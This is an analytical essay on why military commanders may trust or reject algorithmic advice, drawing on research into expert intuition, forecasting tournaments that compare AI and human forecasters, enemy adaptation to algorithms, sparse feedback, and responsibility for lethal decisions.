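Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue reminds the expert of something he has learned. It develops only if the environment provides reliable cues and the expert has practiced for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether he has this skill.

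Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker because both involve much uncertainty, but the best moves reliably improve the odds. They group long-term political forecasts with share prices, where useful cues hardly exist. This is more encouraging for a battalion commander than for a strategist, whose decisions depend more on such forecasts. But cues help only officers who have had the chance to learn them, and unlike a serious poker player, who sees thousands of hands, an officer may retire without ever commanding in battle.

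Expertise can also vary within one headquarters. In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein cite, James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the occupations with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly. An officer who is rightly confident about what an object in a photograph is may be just as confident about why the enemy moved it there, though he has had far less feedback on that kind of question.

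"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that algorithms beat people in two different settings. When cues are weak, a statistical method detects them better and uses them more consistently. When events are highly predictable, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. But building an algorithm requires the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and enough benefit to justify the cost. Conditions must also be unlikely to change so much that the algorithm becomes obsolete.

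A program for spotting launchers could meet these requirements for a while. A program for judging whether a nuclear-armed rival will escalate would have few similar cases to draw on and could go out of date with a change of leader. The commander's intuition and the algorithm may both be poor at that task, so evidence that one performs badly doesn't show that the other performs well.

### Fireground commanders

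Klein's view of intuition came partly from research for the US Army. According to his account, published by the USDA Forest Service, the Army wanted data on decisions in real, stressful situations, and he thought urban firefighters would be a good example of people expert at making them. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about a difficult incident, and identified 156 points at which the officer in command could have acted differently.

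Fewer than 12% of these cases showed any sign that the fire commander had compared two or more options. In over 80%, he recognised the situation as a familiar type and chose the action that usually suits it. Klein's later model adds that commanders imagine carrying out the action, and change it or try another only if they foresee a problem. The interviewers probably did not lead the firefighters to this answer, because they looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

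Commanders who decide like this might reject software however accurate it is, because a program that ranks three courses of action is little use to someone who settled on a plan before consulting it. A program that checked the commander's reading of the situation might suit him better. For example, it could point out that an enemy unit he believes is retreating has left its fuel lorries in place.

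However, Klein and colleagues relied on the fire commanders' memories, and described their decisions without testing them against an algorithm's. The Army used the results in later research on tactical staff at Fort Leavenworth, but unlike military commanders, fire commanders soon see whether a decision worked and don't face an enemy who may try to deceive them. Even so, experience can mislead fire commanders. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the structural supports had unexpected damage.

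### Political experts and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts on strategic questions. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions about subjects such as elections, inflation and war in Korea. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than both. Access to classified information did not distinguish the better experts from the worse ones. The better experts used many kinds of evidence and were less sure of themselves than the worse ones, who tended to apply one big idea to everything.

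If statistical models could beat the experts in this research, the political events must have been partly predictable, at least over the few years that most of the questions covered. Kahneman and Klein therefore went too far when they concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because the experts did no better than newspaper readers.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, also found some predictability over longer periods. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the results only modestly support trusting specialists. These comparisons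 do not show whether the experts would have accepted a better model's forecasts.

A mechanical rule can improve a strategic judgement even without a record of past wars. If the chance of an attack is *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one attack in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A staff's estimate of a 2% risk each month therefore implies a 38% risk over two years. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up. A commander who accepted the 2% but rejected the 38% would be making an arithmetic mistake, unless he had reason to expect the monthly risk to fall.

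### AI forecasters in late 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, now sets a team of its best human forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on similar questions, whose answers nobody yet knows. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better.

| Round | Bots' score against people | Statistically clear lead for people? |
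|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would show one at least as large more than 90% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a headquarters that chose its software carelessly could do much worse than the best bots.

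Another comparison, ForecastBench, also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance on newer questions.

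Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in that exercise, although they do better in teams. It also argues that the questions were unlike those decision-makers bring to the company, which concern novel geopolitical problems with little data. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its second point applies directly to command.

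Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. A military staff worried about a secret attack may have no well-informed market price to start from.

Even so, language models are clearly getting better at forecasting. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that they could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but Metaculus's scores support his new view.

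An AI that matches the best human forecasters may well forecast better than a commander, who is probably not one of them. Tetlock's experts struggled to forecast better in their own fields than experts from other fields did, so an officer's knowledge of a region may help him less than he expects. If he ignores a leading AI system on a short-range question that public information can answer, he is probably making a mistake. This is an inference, because the forecasting contests did not test officers with secret intelligence against the AI.

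### Evidence on operational and strategic decisions

A commander with a good forecast that a rival will attack must still decide whether to reinforce, negotiate or strike first. The forecasting tournaments do not score such choices.

The US Air Force has reported more direct evidence from a 2025 experiment in battle management. The best program's recommendations were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's, and the program was much faster. This is a notable result for tactical planning, but a viable plan is only one that could work. It may not be the best plan available, and it may not succeed against an enemy trying to defeat it.

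Games do have winners, and in 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. But Diplomacy has fixed rules, every player can see every piece, and a program can practise by playing it repeatedly.

No published study appears to show that AI makes better operational or strategic decisions than commanders do in real campaigns or crises. An officer who rejects AI advice on these decisions may be wrong, but without such evidence nobody can call the rejection algorithm aversion.

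### An opponent who adapts to the algorithm

An enemy who learns what a program looks for can disguise his launchers, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance in response to a hospital's software. Suppose the program finds 90% of ordinary launchers and an officer finds 70%. The enemy then disguises two-thirds of his launchers in a way that cuts the program's detection rate for them to 30%. The program now finds only half of all the launchers. If the disguise does not fool the officer, he still finds 70%, but the program's earlier record would not have revealed that he had become more accurate than the program.

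Even programs far stronger than any person can have such weaknesses. In research published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, although it did not play Go well in general. Skilled human players could learn the same method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

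The consistency that makes formulas accurate in hospitals can therefore be a weakness in war. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Hay, an army research psychologist, adds that AI users tend to arrive at similar solutions. Units that all rely on the same system could be easier for an enemy to anticipate.

Officers have more reason to reject an algorithm when the enemy can adapt to it, especially after it has been in use long enough for the enemy to study. This does not show that officers generally judge better than algorithms. A disguise may fool officers too, and armies used dummy tanks to deceive human observers long before they had computers.

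An officer who has learned to expect deception may also reject the program out of general suspicion. A good record from last year should not completely reassure him. Trials in which a team tried to deceive both the officer and the program would give him a better reason to trust or reject it. The army would have to repeat these trials as the enemy changed its methods.

### Few wars to learn from

Suppose a program answers 70% of yes-or-no questions about a rival correctly and a staff answers 60% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A test would need about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the program is better. Forecasting tournaments and hospitals can collect that many cases, but no army fights that many campaigns against comparable enemies.

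When there are few cases, one event can change who appears to have judged well. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their long-range forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Testing a language model on old wars is difficult because the model may have read how they ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the outcomes. War games can supply new cases, but their organisers have to invent the enemy's decisions, which are what a strategic forecast is meant to predict.

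Scarce feedback makes it more reasonable to reject an algorithm's strategic advice, because the algorithm has no adequate track record. It also makes rejection more likely for a worse reason: an officer who seldom learns that he was wrong has little cause to doubt himself. Even clear feedback may not reduce his confidence. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could tell how well they would do, and he still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value.

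Target identification produces far more cases, but the records can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so spread the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if a unit recorded everyone it killed as a combatant, its officers and software would always appear to be right, and the records would be worthless as evidence of their accuracy.

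### Orders to use a system

An army can order officers to use a system and punish those who refuse. Clinicians seldom faced that kind of pressure, and the physicians in Pittsburgh could leave the cardiac worksheets in the dispenser. Open refusal should therefore be easier to overcome in an army, as it was in consumer lending, where managers could take the decision away from loan officers.

But an order does not ensure that officers use the advice well. An officer can open the program, record that he consulted it and then do what he had already decided. He can also accept every recommendation to stay out of trouble.

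Whether a subordinate has good reason to defer depends on how much testing the order is based on. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a young statistician in the Second World War. He did the kind of scorekeeping that Meehl wanted and found that the month-long weather forecasts the army used were worthless. He warned his superiors, but it made no difference. They replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

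Rank may also discourage people from pointing out a mistake. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before acting. A lieutenant who doubts a program has a further reason to keep quiet if his colonel has endorsed it.

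A senior commander has fewer superiors who can order him to rely on an algorithm, and he may decide how much everyone below him must rely on it. His aversion or over-reliance can therefore affect thousands of decisions that he never sees.

### Responsibility for deaths

A physician's mistake can kill a patient he was trying to help. A commander may decide to kill people, and he is also responsible for his own soldiers if he holds back. If a program labels a vehicle a launcher, fear of killing a family is a good reason to want more certainty before firing. But fear of losing his soldiers may tempt him to fire even when the program labels the vehicle harmless.

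The stakes justify demanding stronger evidence, but they don't justify preferring the officer's judgement to the program's, because his impression of the vehicle should have to meet the same standard.

Responsibility could make officers either more or less likely to reject an algorithm's advice. In the experiments with mock jurors, people tended to blame a doctor less if he had agreed with the AI. Hay expects similar pressure on commanders. He argues that an officer who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. But he gives no data on officers, and the Israeli military personnel in the targeting experiments were especially reluctant to rely on AI when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

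If an army agreed beforehand which mistakes an officer is responsible for and which are the responsibility of those who approved the system, the officer might worry less about blame and judge its advice on its merits.

### Fear of a rival's advantage

Fear of losing to a rival who uses AI may lead commanders to defer to it without evidence that it is accurate. Hay writes that there is "no doubt" the side that makes better use of AI will have an advantage. His main reason is that AI can process in seconds what would take trained soldiers hundreds of hours. He does not compare the accuracy of decisions made by AI and by soldiers.

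Speed can justify relying on a program that is less accurate than an officer with time to think. Suppose an officer is right 80% of the time when he has ten minutes and 55% of the time when he has ten seconds, while a program answers at once and is right 70% of the time. He should use the program if a missile will hit in ten seconds, but his own judgement if he has ten minutes, even if his rival has an equally fast program. The argument from speed therefore still depends on measuring how accurate the officer and the program are in the time the decision allows.

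Competition pushed lenders to adopt algorithms and also gave them evidence of whether the algorithms worked, because a bank saw its own losses within a few years. Armies keep the performance of their systems secret and may not fight a comparable enemy for decades. An army that hears that a rival has adopted AI learns only that the rival believes in it, or wants others to think so. If the rival adopted AI after hearing the same rumour about the first army, neither has any evidence that it works.

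The harm from a mistake also spreads further. A lender with a bad scoring system mostly loses its own money. Two armies with untested warning systems could each mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, and mobilise in response until both warnings came true. Commanders may well defer to these systems for fear of falling behind, but that fear is not evidence that the warnings are right.

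Hay himself warns against rushing AI into use. He recalls that most of the tanks Britain sent to the Somme in 1916 broke down, got stuck in mud or advanced without a real plan for using them alongside other forces. In Vietnam, American soldiers received M16 rifles with little training and no cleaning kits, and their army, like the British, discovered the faults in combat, when the rifles jammed.
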